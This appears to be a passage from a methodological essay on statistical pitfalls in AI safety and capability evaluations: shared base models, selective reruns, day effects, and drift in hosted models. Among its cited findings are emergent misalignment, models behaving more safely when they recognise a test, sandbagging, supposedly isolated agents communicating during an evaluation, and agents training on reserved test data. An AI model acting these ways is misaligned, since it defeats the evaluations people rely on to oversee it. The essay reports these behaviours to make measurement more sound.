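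They also show that the shared uncertainty cancels from any weighted sum whose weights add up to zero, such as run 3's score minus the average of all eight runs. A developer choosing which run to release needs only comparisons of this kind, so uncertainty about the recipe's average does not affect the choice.

### Negative correlation in a finite set

In an infinite exchangeable sequence, the covariance between two observations can't be negative, because it equals a variance. But in a finite set of N exchangeable observations, the correlation between any two can be as low as −1/(N − 1), which is −0.14 for eight observations.

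For example, a developer might randomly divide a pool of safety examples into eight parts and post-train one run on each. A run that gets unusually useful examples leaves fewer for the others. If refusal rates depended only on how useful the examples were, the eight run effects would sum to zero and any two would correlate at −0.14. The runs are exchangeable, but the developer can't add a ninth because the pool is used up, so de Finetti's theorem does not apply.

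Random-effects models can't represent this negative correlation. They use the recipe variance as the covariance between two runs of one recipe, and the run variance as the covariance between two replicates of one run, and neither variance can be negative. In the example, the average of the eight runs would be the same however the developer divided the pool, but the usual formula would give it a standard error of about 1.5 points. The developer could not detect this mistake from the scores alone, because a correlation that is equal for every pair of runs leaves no pattern in the differences between them, and would have to know how the data were divided.

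### Exchangeability within groups

Sometimes items are exchangeable only within groups. Lin and colleagues use a hierarchy for the knowledge test MMLU, with questions grouped into subjects and subjects into broader domains, so an algebra question can be swapped with another algebra question but not with a law question.

Training runs that start from the same base model tend to resemble each other. An analyst can swap two post-training runs of one base model, or two base models along with everything built on them, without changing the data's structure, but swapping single post-training runs between base models would change it. De Finetti's two steps then become three: drawing a distribution for the recipe, drawing a distribution for each base model from the recipe's distribution, and drawing each post-training run from its base model's distribution.

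### Models built on the same pretraining run

The jailbreak study by Chang and colleagues, published in October 2026, measured how much a shared base model matters. For each pair of its 150 models, the researchers correlated how often the two failed to refuse each jailbreak prompt, and corrected the result for sampling noise:

| What the two models share | Average correlation across prompts |
|---|---|
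| Recipe and pretraining run | 0.984 |
| Recipe only | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Sharing a pretraining run mattered far more than sharing a recipe, and it mattered more in all 25 recipes. Of 91 jailbreak templates, the same one was most effective against two models 67% of the time if they shared a pretraining run, but only 27% of the time if they shared just the recipe.

These correlations compare two models across prompts on a single metric, whereas a run-level correlation compares two metrics across runs. They also don't measure how similar two models' failure rates are, because adding 10 points to a model's failure rate on every prompt would leave its correlations unchanged.

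Chang and colleagues analysed the average failure rates separately. The recipe accounted for 49% of the variance between models (95% interval 12% to 70%), the pretraining run for 32% (16% to 59%) and the post-training seed for 19% (11% to 37%). We can put the per-prompt correlations in the same form. If failure rates vary equally across prompts for every model, the correlation between two models is the share of that variance they have in common:

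| Source | Variance across prompts | Variance of average failure rates |
|---|---|---|
| Common to all models | 78% | none |
| Recipe | 3% | 49% |
| Pretraining run | 17% | 32% |
| Post-training seed | 2% | 19% |

Most of the agreement across prompts comes from some jailbreaks working better than others on every model. When the researchers subtracted the strength of each template and the difficulty of each request, the gap between models that shared a pretraining run and those that shared only a recipe grew from 0.210 to 0.525 on the prompts where they could do this. The post-training seed barely affects which prompts succeed but noticeably affects how many do, so an analyst should check exchangeability separately for each metric.

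The judge labelled many refusals as failures, and correcting for this lowered the average failure rate from 53% to 28%. If the judge repeated the same mistakes on similar models, it could have made them look more alike than they were. Two of the researchers therefore labelled 1,200 responses from four models by hand. The gap between the two kinds of pair was 0.16 (interval 0.04 to 0.29) by their labels and 0.20 by the judge's. The main models all had 1 billion parameters and went through nearly the same post-training, so the shares may differ for larger models or other recipes.

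#### Repeating a seed

In the models Chang and colleagues tested, repeating a pretraining run with the same seed changed the results almost as much as using a new seed. They pretrained one base model twice more with its original seed, data and code. Graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order, and in a separate test, runs with the same seed had slightly different weights after the first training step. Models built on different runs from this one seed correlated at 0.844, compared with 0.814 for different seeds of that recipe and 0.985 for a shared pretraining run. On harmless prompts, they agreed slightly less than models from different seeds did.

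Repeating post-training, by contrast, gave nearly the same results. The researchers repeated it for 12 models with the same base model and seed, changing only how the processors divided up the work. Each new model correlated with its predecessor at about 1.00 after correction, and their average failure rates differed by less than a point. Counting such repeats as new runs would therefore mean counting nearly the same run twice.

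Models trained from the same base model can also share part of their post-training, which often has two stages: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then preference optimization, which trains the model to favour the better of two answers. Models that share the first stage form a smaller group within those that share a base model. In one check, Chang and colleagues started from one fine-tuned model and ran only the second stage with three different seeds. Refusal rates differed by 2.8 to 7.6 points, depending on the source of the prompts.

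#### Six models that count as 3.7

Models with a common base repeat some of the same luck, so they provide less information than the same number of independent models. Take the six models of one recipe in this study, two from each of three pretraining runs. The variance between them, in the units of the percentages above, is 32 + 19 = 51. The average of all six contains three pretraining effects and six post-training effects:

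variance of the average = 32/3 + 19/6 = 13.8

The average of n independent models would have a variance of 51/n. Setting this equal to 13.8 gives n = 3.7, so the six models estimate the recipe's average about as precisely as 3.7 independent ones. The shares are uncertain, but the result only rises to 4.6 with the lower limit for pretraining and the upper limit for post-training, and only falls to 3.3 with the reverse.

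With six models, the standard error of a recipe's average failure rate is about 1.8 percentage points. An analyst who treated the models as independent would report 1.4. With only three pretraining runs, no number of extra post-training seeds could raise the effective sample size above 4.8 independent models.

The effective sample size is slightly different for a correlation. If capability's variance were split between the two levels in the same way as safety's, and the two metrics had the same correlation at both levels, the six models would provide about as much information as 4.3 independent ones.

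In the running example, the base model counts as part of the recipe, so the eight post-training runs are exchangeable for any claim about that base model. If the developer also wanted to make a claim about new pretraining runs, and the variance shares matched those in the jailbreak study, the eight runs would count as only 1.5 independent runs.

To find shared ancestry, the analyst should look at the training records instead of relying on a test. With three base models and two post-training runs of each, a standard test for differences between base models would detect the differences in this study only about a quarter of the time, even with noiseless scores. The repair is to add a level for the base model. In the earlier brms code, two terms replace the single run term:

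```
(1 |p| pretraining) + (1 |r| pretraining:posttraining)
```

This gives one correlation between capability and safety across base models and another across post-training runs of the same base model, which is the one a developer needs when choosing between those runs.

### Selection among runs

Developers often discard runs with poor results. The remaining runs can still be exchangeable with each other, but they aren't exchangeable with the discarded runs or with the next run of the recipe. They come from the distribution of runs that pass the selection, where the correlation between safety and capability metrics can be very different from the correlation across all runs.

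Suppose capability and safety are unrelated across runs and vary equally. The developer adds the two scores and keeps the better half of the runs. A run with low capability can only survive if its safety is high, and the reverse, so the survivors appear to show a trade-off. We can calculate its size from the sum and the difference of the two metrics:

1. If each metric has a variance of 1 and a normal distribution, the sum and the difference each have a variance of 2 and are independent.
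2. Keeping the upper half of the sums multiplies their variance by 1 − 2/π, or 0.363. The variance of the differences stays the same.
3. The correlation between the metrics is (variance of sum − variance of difference) ÷ (variance of sum + variance of difference).

This gives (0.727 − 2) ÷ (0.727 + 2) = −0.47. Milder selection has a smaller effect:

| Share of runs kept | Correlation among survivors |
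|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 90% | −0.17 |
| 75% | −0.30 |
| 50% | −0.47 |
| 25% | −0.61 |

Selection can also exaggerate a real trade-off or hide a real positive relationship. Keeping only the better half of the runs would change a true correlation of −0.6 to −0.83, and one of +0.47 to zero.

Selection on capability alone can change the correlation without changing the slope. In the running example, keeping only the more capable half of the runs would shrink the run-level correlation from −0.6 to −0.41, because the remaining runs differ less in capability. Each extra point of capability would still go with 1.2 fewer points of refusal rate. An analyst who suspects this kind of selection can therefore trust the slope more than the correlation.

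To check for selection, the developer needs a log of every run it started, with the seed, the reason for stopping or discarding the run, and any scores from before that decision. Without a log, gaps in the list of seeds are a warning sign. Chang and colleagues come close to this standard by accounting for all their computing time, including jobs that did not complete. In the batch of 156 models that includes their main 150, incomplete jobs used 16.5 of about 4,970 processor-hours. Post-training a single model took about 30 processor-hours, so the incomplete jobs can't account for many finished models that the researchers left out.

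The best repair is to evaluate the discarded runs and include them. If the developer measured capability for 16 runs but tested safety only for the best eight, the joint model should include all 16 capability scores and treat the other eight safety scores as missing. The model can then account for the selection because it includes the scores used to make it. If the capability scores of the discarded runs have also been lost, the analyst has to model the selection with a normal distribution truncated below the cut-off. The results then depend heavily on knowing the cut-off and on the normal distribution being correct.

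### Changes during the project

Developers usually do training runs one after another and learn from the early ones. If they change a setting after the fourth run, the run numbers carry information, and swapping run 2 with run 7 would change an analyst's conclusions. Strictly speaking, the later runs belong to a new recipe.

Suppose that after four of the eight runs in the running example, the developer fixes a problem in the training data, which raises capability by 3 points and refusal rates by 6. Runs before the change are then 1.5 and 3 points below the overall averages, and later runs are the same distances above. This adds 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 to the covariance, 2.25 to the capability variance and 9 to the safety variance:

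correlation across all runs = (−4.8 + 4.5) ÷ √(6.25 × 25) = −0.02

The trade-off of −0.6 is present both before and after the change, but pooling the two periods hides it almost completely. Pooling across a change that improved safety but reduced capability would instead make the trade-off look stronger.

Changes made in response to bad results are especially easy to misread. If a run has a refusal rate of 72% when the recipe averages 80%, the next run will be 8 points better on average even if the developer changes nothing. A developer who changed the learning rate in between might credit that change with the improvement.

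Even a purely technical change is worth checking. After training their first 20 models, Chang and colleagues switched to a faster way of dividing supervised fine-tuning between GPUs. They had already compared several options in short trials with the same data, batch size and learning rate. One option raised the training loss on 44 of 48 steps, and they rejected it. The option they chose ran supervised fine-tuning about three times as fast.

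Before adopting the new setting, the researchers set limits on how far a test model could differ from the originals. The test model passed, though on one measure it came within 0.1% of the limit. They then retrained 12 of the earlier models with the new setting. The refusal rates for individual prompt sources moved by at most 2.23 points, and the average shift was between 0.11 and 0.41 points towards fewer refusals. They still avoided mixing old and new models within their main comparisons. This was sensible because a small shift in the same direction on every prompt source could matter in a study of small differences.

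Runs can also differ in ways that the seed number doesn't show. The smaller base models in the study, with 150 and 300 million parameters, came from DataDecide, a public collection in which some seeds were trained far longer than others. One run with 150 million parameters reached 351,260 steps, while the standard schedule was about 38,000. Chang and colleagues took all the checkpoints of a given model size at the same step, but they note that the learning rate at that step may have differed between seeds.

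A plot of each metric in training order is a useful check, although eight runs give it little power. A jump of 6 points in the refusal rate after the fourth run would be statistically significant only about 30% of the time with four replicates per run. A dated record of every change is therefore more reliable. The repair is to add the change as a covariate, which gives each period its own average on both metrics:

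```
bf(mvbind(capability, safety) ~ phase + (1 |r| run))
```

The run-level correlation then comes only from differences within each period. Each new period uses up one degree of freedom, so this doesn't work for a developer who adjusts something after every run and therefore has eight recipes with one run each.

### A behaviour that appears in only some runs

In the random-effects model, runs vary smoothly around one average. If a behaviour appears in some runs and not in others, the runs come from a mixture of two groups. They can still be exchangeable as long as nobody knows which run is in which group. But the assumption of a normal distribution fails, and a single correlation can misrepresent both groups.

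#### Evidence from emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is a plausible example. It occurs when a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, begins to give harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested 12 open models with two seeds each. They fine-tuned each model on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. Both versions completed 240 neutral sentences three times, and a language model rated the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment.

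Two models became significantly more misaligned on both seeds and three on only one seed. The other seven did not show the effect. The table gives the loss of alignment from insecure code compared with secure code:

| Model | Seed 100 | Seed 200 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
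| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

The last three models count as misaligned on one seed but not the other. They could be mixtures, with misalignment present in some runs and absent in others, or run effects could vary smoothly, with some runs happening to cross the significance threshold. A loss of 0.99 was not significant for Llama, while a loss of 1.00 was significant for Qwen3-30B-Base. The largest gap between seeds, 1.36 points, was for DeepSeek-V3.1, which counts as misaligned on both. These results are equally consistent with both explanations, and two seeds per model are too few to distinguish them.

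The timing of the effect is a better reason to expect mixtures. Schreiber and Goldstein also tested checkpoints during the roughly 40 steps of fine-tuning. For Qwen3-235B, the last checkpoint without significant misalignment was at step 24 on one seed and step 12 on the other. If training had ended at step 20, only one run would have been misaligned, although both eventually became so. When a behaviour starts abruptly and at different times in different runs, stopping them all at the same step can split them into two groups.

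Other studies suggest caution about attributing such differences to the seed. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) varied the learning schedule for one narrow fine-tuning task to look for alternative outcomes. It found no strong runs that were better aligned at a similar or lower training loss, which counts against a separate, well-aligned group of runs for that task. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. Two groups of runs might therefore differ in some unrecorded detail of their data, in which case the analyst needs a covariate instead of a mixture model.

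#### How a mixture changes the correlation

If a share p of runs has the behaviour, and it shifts capability by d₁ and safety by d₂, then

covariance across all runs = covariance within groups + p(1 − p) × d₁ × d₂

Suppose one in ten runs of the running example's recipe develops a fault that lowers capability by 5 points and the refusal rate by 20. The fault adds 0.09 × 100 = 9 to the covariance, raising it from −4.8 to +4.2. It also raises the capability variance from 4 to 6.25 and the safety variance from 16 to 52. The correlation across all runs is then +0.23, although it is still −0.6 among the faulty runs and among the rest.

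The positive correlation holds across all runs, but it would mislead a developer who wants to release the most capable run. Faulty runs have low capability and would rarely be chosen, so the developer is nearly always choosing between ordinary runs, where higher capability goes with lower safety.

The correlation the developer sees also depends on how many faulty runs happen to be in the sample. Eight runs have a 43% chance of including none, in which case the true run effects would correlate at around −0.6. With one faulty run among the eight, the correlation would be around +0.36.

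#### Checking for a mixture and fitting one

Plotting the runs' capability against their safety can show whether they form two clusters or one run lies far from the rest, but an overall score might hide these differences. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares models fine-tuned on 13 datasets across eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, and points out that two models with the same misalignment rate can be misaligned in entirely different ways. Its comparisons are between datasets and models, but the same could be true of runs, so the analyst should also plot each behaviour separately and read some transcripts.

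Finding no faulty runs among eight is compatible with a fault rate as high as 31%, using a one-sided 95% limit. The developer would need 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one faulty run if the fault rate were one in ten.

With enough runs, including several in each group, the analyst can fit a mixture model to estimate the share of runs in each group, each group's averages and the correlation within each group. With seven ordinary runs and one outlier, the analyst can more realistically report the correlation with and without the outlier, and give the fault rate separately. If one run in eight is faulty, the 95% interval for the fault rate is 0.3% to 53%.

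Dropping the outlier because of its scores would be another form of selection. The developer can more safely classify runs with a rule set before looking at the scores and based on evidence other than the two metrics, such as a sudden jump in the training loss or a behaviour that appears in the transcripts.

Early stopping can remove a mixture, but it also affects the correlation between safety and capability. Schreiber and Goldstein recommend keeping the last checkpoint before misalignment appears, which on average preserved 93% of what the model had learned of the narrow task. For Qwen3-235B, it preserved 97% on one seed and only 75% on the other. If a developer stopped every run this way, the runs would look similar on safety and differ more on capability, because the stopping rule holds safety near a fixed level. A correlation between the metrics would then partly reflect the stopping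 rule. Also evaluating every run at the same step would show how the metrics are related without the rule's effect.

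## When repeated evaluations of one model are not exchangeable

The joint model treats differences between replicates of a run as noise and everything they share as part of the run. This is correct only if all replicates of a run use the same weights under the same conditions and no replicate affects another. Conditions must also be comparable between runs. If the developer tests run 3 on an overloaded server, the overload degrades all of its replicates equally. The replicates are still exchangeable with each other, but the model includes the degradation in run 3's effect.

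### Testing each run on its own day

Suppose the developer in the running example tests one run per day for eight days, with four replicates each. Each day shifts both metrics by the same random amount, with a standard deviation of 3 points, perhaps because the language model that judges both tests is more lenient on some days. The four replicates of a run share that day's shift, so the days add 3² = 9 to the variance between runs on each metric and 9 to the covariance:

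estimated run-level correlation = (−4.8 + 9) ÷ √[(4 + 9) × (16 + 9)] = +0.23

The true correlation is −0.6. Taking more replicates on the same day makes the wrong estimate more precise without correcting it. The faulty design also appears more reliable than a sound one, because day effects are mistaken for differences between runs. This raises the apparent reliability of four replicates from 0.80 to 0.93 for capability and from 0.64 to 0.74 for safety.

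The repair is to spread every run's replicates over the same days, for example by testing all eight runs once on each of four days. Every run's average then contains the same four shifts, which cancel when the analyst compares runs. The joint model also needs a term for the day:

```
bf(mvbind(capability, safety) ~ day + (1 |r| run))
```

Here `day` is a categorical variable. Without this term, the model treats the day shifts as correlated noise within runs and subtracts noise that isn't present in the comparison between runs. The estimated run covariance would be (−19.2 − 9) ÷ 4 = −7.05 and the run variances 1.75 and 13.75, which gives an impossible correlation of about −1.44.

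| Arrangement of the replicates | Correlation of run averages | Joint model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Each run on its own day | +0.19 | +0.23 |
| All runs on the same four days, no day term | −0.43 | −1.44 |
| All runs on the same four days, with day term | −0.43 | −0.60 |
| Each of the 32 replicates on a separate day | −0.18 | −0.60 |

In the last arrangement, the day effects are replicate noise, with a noise correlation of 0.37, so the joint model can remove them. But the extra noise makes the estimate less precise.

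### Changes to hosted models

A developer testing its own models can keep the weights fixed. But outside evaluators usually reach a model through a provider's API, and developers often use a hosted model as the judge. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes version drift, where the provider changes how it delivers the same model, from product drift, where it serves a different model under the same name. Neither change is visible in the responses.

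Such changes seem to be common. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks on 189 hosted models for more than four months. Each check requested a single token (a word or part of one) and recorded the probabilities the model gave to the possible choices. The checks found 37 suspected changes in 29 models, and 34 of the changes were to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A small shift in probabilities may not change a safety score, but larger changes happen too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

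If something changes while the developer is evaluating the runs one by one, the change separates the early runs from the late ones, as a day effect would. If every run has replicates from before and after the change, the analyst can include the change as a covariate.

There is less evidence that the time of testing matters when the model stays the same. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) asked a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics question ten times every three hours for almost three months. They found no long-term drift, but attributed 20% of the variance in the ten-answer averages to daily and weekly rhythms, which may occur because providers save computation when demand is high.

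Judging by their figures, much of this pattern could be chance. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, so averages of ten would have a variance of about 0.0068 even if time had no effect. The reported results imply a total variance of about 0.0069. They also tested almost 90 frequencies at the 5% level without correcting for the number of tests, and found six peaks where chance alone would produce about four. A real time effect could have a standard deviation anywhere from zero to about 3 points, so the 3-point shift in the worked example is near the upper limit for a model that hasn't changed. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) reports fairly stable average results for GPT-4.1 over five days, although the model responded faster at the weekend.

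### Hardware, caches and provider routes

An AI agent works inside a computing environment, so hardware can affect its score directly. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports tests of one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of programming and system tasks, under six limits on memory and processing power. The model's success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with the strictest limits. On SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs, having five times as much memory raised the success rate by only 1.5 points.

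Limits like these can shift capability and safety scores in opposite directions, because attempts that end early look less capable but safer. Suppose the developer tests half the runs with generous limits, which raise the capability score by 6 points and lower the safety score by 6. This adds 9 to each variance and subtracts 9 from the covariance, so the correlation of −0.6 would appear as −0.77. A true correlation of zero would appear as −0.50.

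Caches can also differ between evaluations that look identical. A prompt cache stores the results of processing earlier text so that the provider doesn't have to process it again at every step of a conversation. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, in a total of 584 attempts. With one hosted model, the cache supplied 92% to 98% of the input for the agents pi and Codex, but only 2% to 11% for Claude Code. At list prices, an attempt cost $1.86 with Claude Code and $0.08 with pi, and most of the difference was due to caching. Claude Code's cache worked normally with other models from the same provider.

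The cache failure raised the cost, but the study shows no effect on scores. A working cache shouldn't change a model's answers. But if an evaluation stopped each attempt at a fixed cost, agents with a failed cache would be stopped sooner and would probably score lower.

An evaluator may also have to change providers partway through an evaluation. In *UNSATZ*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) tested how well agents discover the equations behind simulated systems. They planned 80 repeat attempts by GPT 6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, each through the same interface as the agent's first attempt at that system. When their accounts ran out of credit, they moved 34 of the 80 from the developers' own interfaces to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to model providers.

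Over three rounds on the same 20 systems, GPT solved 11, 13 and 13, and Claude solved 9, 8 and 12. The differences between rounds were not significant, but the test did not compare routes. Given the variation between repeated attempts that Ji and colleagues report, comparing the 34 moved attempts with the other 46 would have a standard error of at least 8 points. That comparison would not detect an effect large enough to reverse the correlation in the running example.

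### Ordinary variation between an agent's attempts

Agents' scores vary considerably between repeated runs even when nothing has gone wrong. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran 12 combinations of model, agent software and temperature ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Depending on the combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to 0 didn't remove the variation, because small numerical differences can change an early token and lead the agent to take different steps.

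The standard deviations were at most 1.8 points, slightly below the 2 points assumed for capability in the running example. All were also below the binomial limit for 500 independent tasks. These results don't suggest that conditions shifted much between repeats. The model run on a provider's servers varied about as much as the two that the researchers ran themselves.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found larger variation relative to the differences they wanted to measure. They made 52 attempts with each of six pairings of agent and model, and scored each finished program by the probability that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one. The typical standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107, while the best and worst pairings' averages differed by only 0.0095. When they compared two agents on the same model using three attempts each, the weaker agent scored higher 28% to 44% of the time.

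### Replicates that affect each other

Agents can pass information between replicates through memory, shared files or messages. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that an agent that retains information is a different test subject from one week to the next, even if nobody has changed the system. Separating agents doesn't always stop them from sharing information. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with each other during an evaluation.

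Shared information turns noise into an apparent run effect. For example, an agent might find a shortcut by luck in its first replicate and save it in a file that later replicates read. Suppose half of each metric's noise variance in the running example is common to all replicates of a run, and the noise correlation is +0.3. The shared part adds 2 to the run variance for capability, 18 to that for safety and 1.8 to the covariance:

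estimated run-level correlation = (−4.8 + 1.8) ÷ √[(4 + 2) × (16 + 18)] = −0.21

Adding replicates doesn't average out a chance effect that they all share. Competition between replicates instead makes their scores differ more than independent scores would. For example, if simultaneous replicates share a limit on processing power, one may do better because another does worse. The analyst then overestimates the noise and may find no variation between runs.

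The fix is to start every replicate from the same clean state. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran each attempt in its own container (an isolated software environment), carried nothing over from earlier attempts and blocked all network access except to the model. If the deployed agent will have memory, the developer can instead treat a whole sequence of tasks as one replicate and clear the memory between sequences.

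### Models that recognize a test

A model that recognizes a test may behave more safely than it would with real users. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarizes mixed evidence. When asked, leading models can distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use with accuracy well above chance. Schoen and colleagues changed how often models took covert actions by adding or removing reasoning about being tested. But in a 2026 study of open-weight reasoning models, Knecht and colleagues found that adding or removing such reasoning had at most small effects on the answers.

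Aranguri and Bloom (2026) found that models that mention being tested often behave more safely, though a comparison between models doesn't show that awareness is the cause. Searching transcripts for such remarks may also miss part of the problem, since work by Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) suggests that models can become safer by learning about evaluations during training, even if they never mention being tested.

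Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests when it recognizes a test and 75% otherwise, and it recognizes half of the test prompts. Its measured refusal rate is 85%. If it never mistakes real requests for tests, its refusal rate in real use is 75%, so the evaluation overstates the rate by 10 points. Every replicate has the same expected error, so differences between replicates don't reveal it. Running 400 replicates would give a very precise estimate of 85%, which would still be 10 points too high.

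If the error is the same for every run, it raises the average safety score but leaves the correlation unchanged. It affects the correlation if some runs recognize tests more often than others. If more capable runs were better at recognizing tests, and each point of capability inflated the measured refusal rate by 1.2 points, the trade-off in the running example would disappear from the measured scores, even though the correlation would still be −0.6 with real users.

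To detect this, the developer has to vary the condition, for example by giving every run the same requests in an obvious test format and in one that resembles real use. The difference between the two shows how much each run changes its behaviour, and the developer can correlate capability with safety in the realistic format. The comparison would still miss the problem if a model recognized both formats as tests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that their statistical model of safety benchmarks can detect simple forms of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), but it is unclear how well this method would work on a model that hides the behaviour more carefully.

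### Selective reruns and early stopping

The evaluator can also break exchangeability by rerunning only the evaluations with disappointing results. In Bjarnason and colleagues' data, one agent solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt but 52.9% at least once in five attempts. An evaluator who reran each failed task up to four times and counted any success would report the higher number.

Reruns are reasonable when the infrastructure failed, but the rule for when to rerun should not depend on the score. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for o3 and o4-mini because of infrastructure trouble. If a model scored 70% on those 477, its score on all 500 could be between 66.8% and 71.4%. Dropping crashed tasks can also inflate a score. In Anthropic's tests, 5.8% of tasks crashed under the strictest limits, and most of them would have failed anyway. At that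 crash rate, a model that succeeds on 60% of all tasks would appear to succeed on 63.7% if the evaluator dropped the crashed tasks instead of counting them as failures.

Selective reruns distort the correlation most when the evaluator treats some runs differently from others. Suppose the developer hopes to release one of the more capable runs, so it repeats every safety replicate for the more capable half and keeps the better score of each pair. This raises the average refusal rates of those runs by 3.4 points and leaves the other runs unchanged. The estimated run-level correlation weakens from −0.6 to about −0.3.

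Choosing replicates by capability can favour less safe ones. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that 10 of 312 attempts broke the task's data rules, including the seven with the highest scores. In one pairing of agent and model, four of the 52 attempts trained on data reserved for testing, and all four scored higher than every attempt that followed the rules. An evaluator who kept the highest-scoring of ten attempts from this pairing would get one of these four at least 55% of the time. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka therefore recommend rejecting attempts that break the rules before choosing the best.

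Stopping when a result looks good causes a smaller bias. Suppose the evaluator stops after one replicate if the refusal rate is at least 80%, and otherwise runs a second and averages the two. The reported rate for a run whose true rate is exactly 80% would average 81.2%. Runs with true rates far from 80% would have almost no bias, so the rule also distorts comparisons between runs.

The simplest protection is to fix the number of replicates in advance and keep every result. If the evaluator stopped early but kept all the scores, the joint model can largely account for the stopping rule, as it can for selection among training runs.

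### Checks during and after testing

The easiest check is to subtract each run's average from its replicates and plot what remains against the time of testing. A jump on one date across several runs suggests that conditions changed, and a steady rise from the first replicate to the last suggests that information is passing between replicates. If each run was tested on its own day, the plot can't reveal a day effect, because subtracting the run's average also removes the day's shift.

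Evaluating one fixed reference model every day separates the two. If the day effect is 3 points and the reference has four replicates a day for eight days, a standard test would detect the differences between days about 97% of the time for capability, but only a third of the time for safety, given the running example's noise. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka used a similar comparison for two models they had tested a day apart. The larger model scored 0.0091 higher, and earlier attempts with both models on a single day showed a gain of 0.0075. A change at the provider is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, though they couldn't exclude it.

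The reference model can also make data from a design with one run per day usable. Subtracting the reference model's daily average from each run's average removes the day's shift, provided the day affects both models equally, but it adds the noise in the reference scores. In the example, the correlation after the usual correction for the runs' own noise would be −0.43 instead of +0.23. Correcting for the reference noise too would return it to −0.6.

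Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a related practice, in which teams check for drift by continuously rerunning tasks that an agent almost always passes. These tasks reveal declines well but can't show much improvement, so a reference test for day effects should have a pass rate further from 100%.

The developer should shuffle the order of the runs separately on each day, because a fixed order would always test the same run at the busiest hour. Shuffling prevents shifts that nobody has noticed from consistently favouring the same runs, although it doesn't remove the shifts.

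Finally, the evaluator should record the time of every replicate, the versions of the model, judge and agent software, the hardware limits and the provider's route. A model's name alone is not enough, because the weights behind it can change. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a hypothesis test that uses only the model's answers to check whether they have changed since the start.
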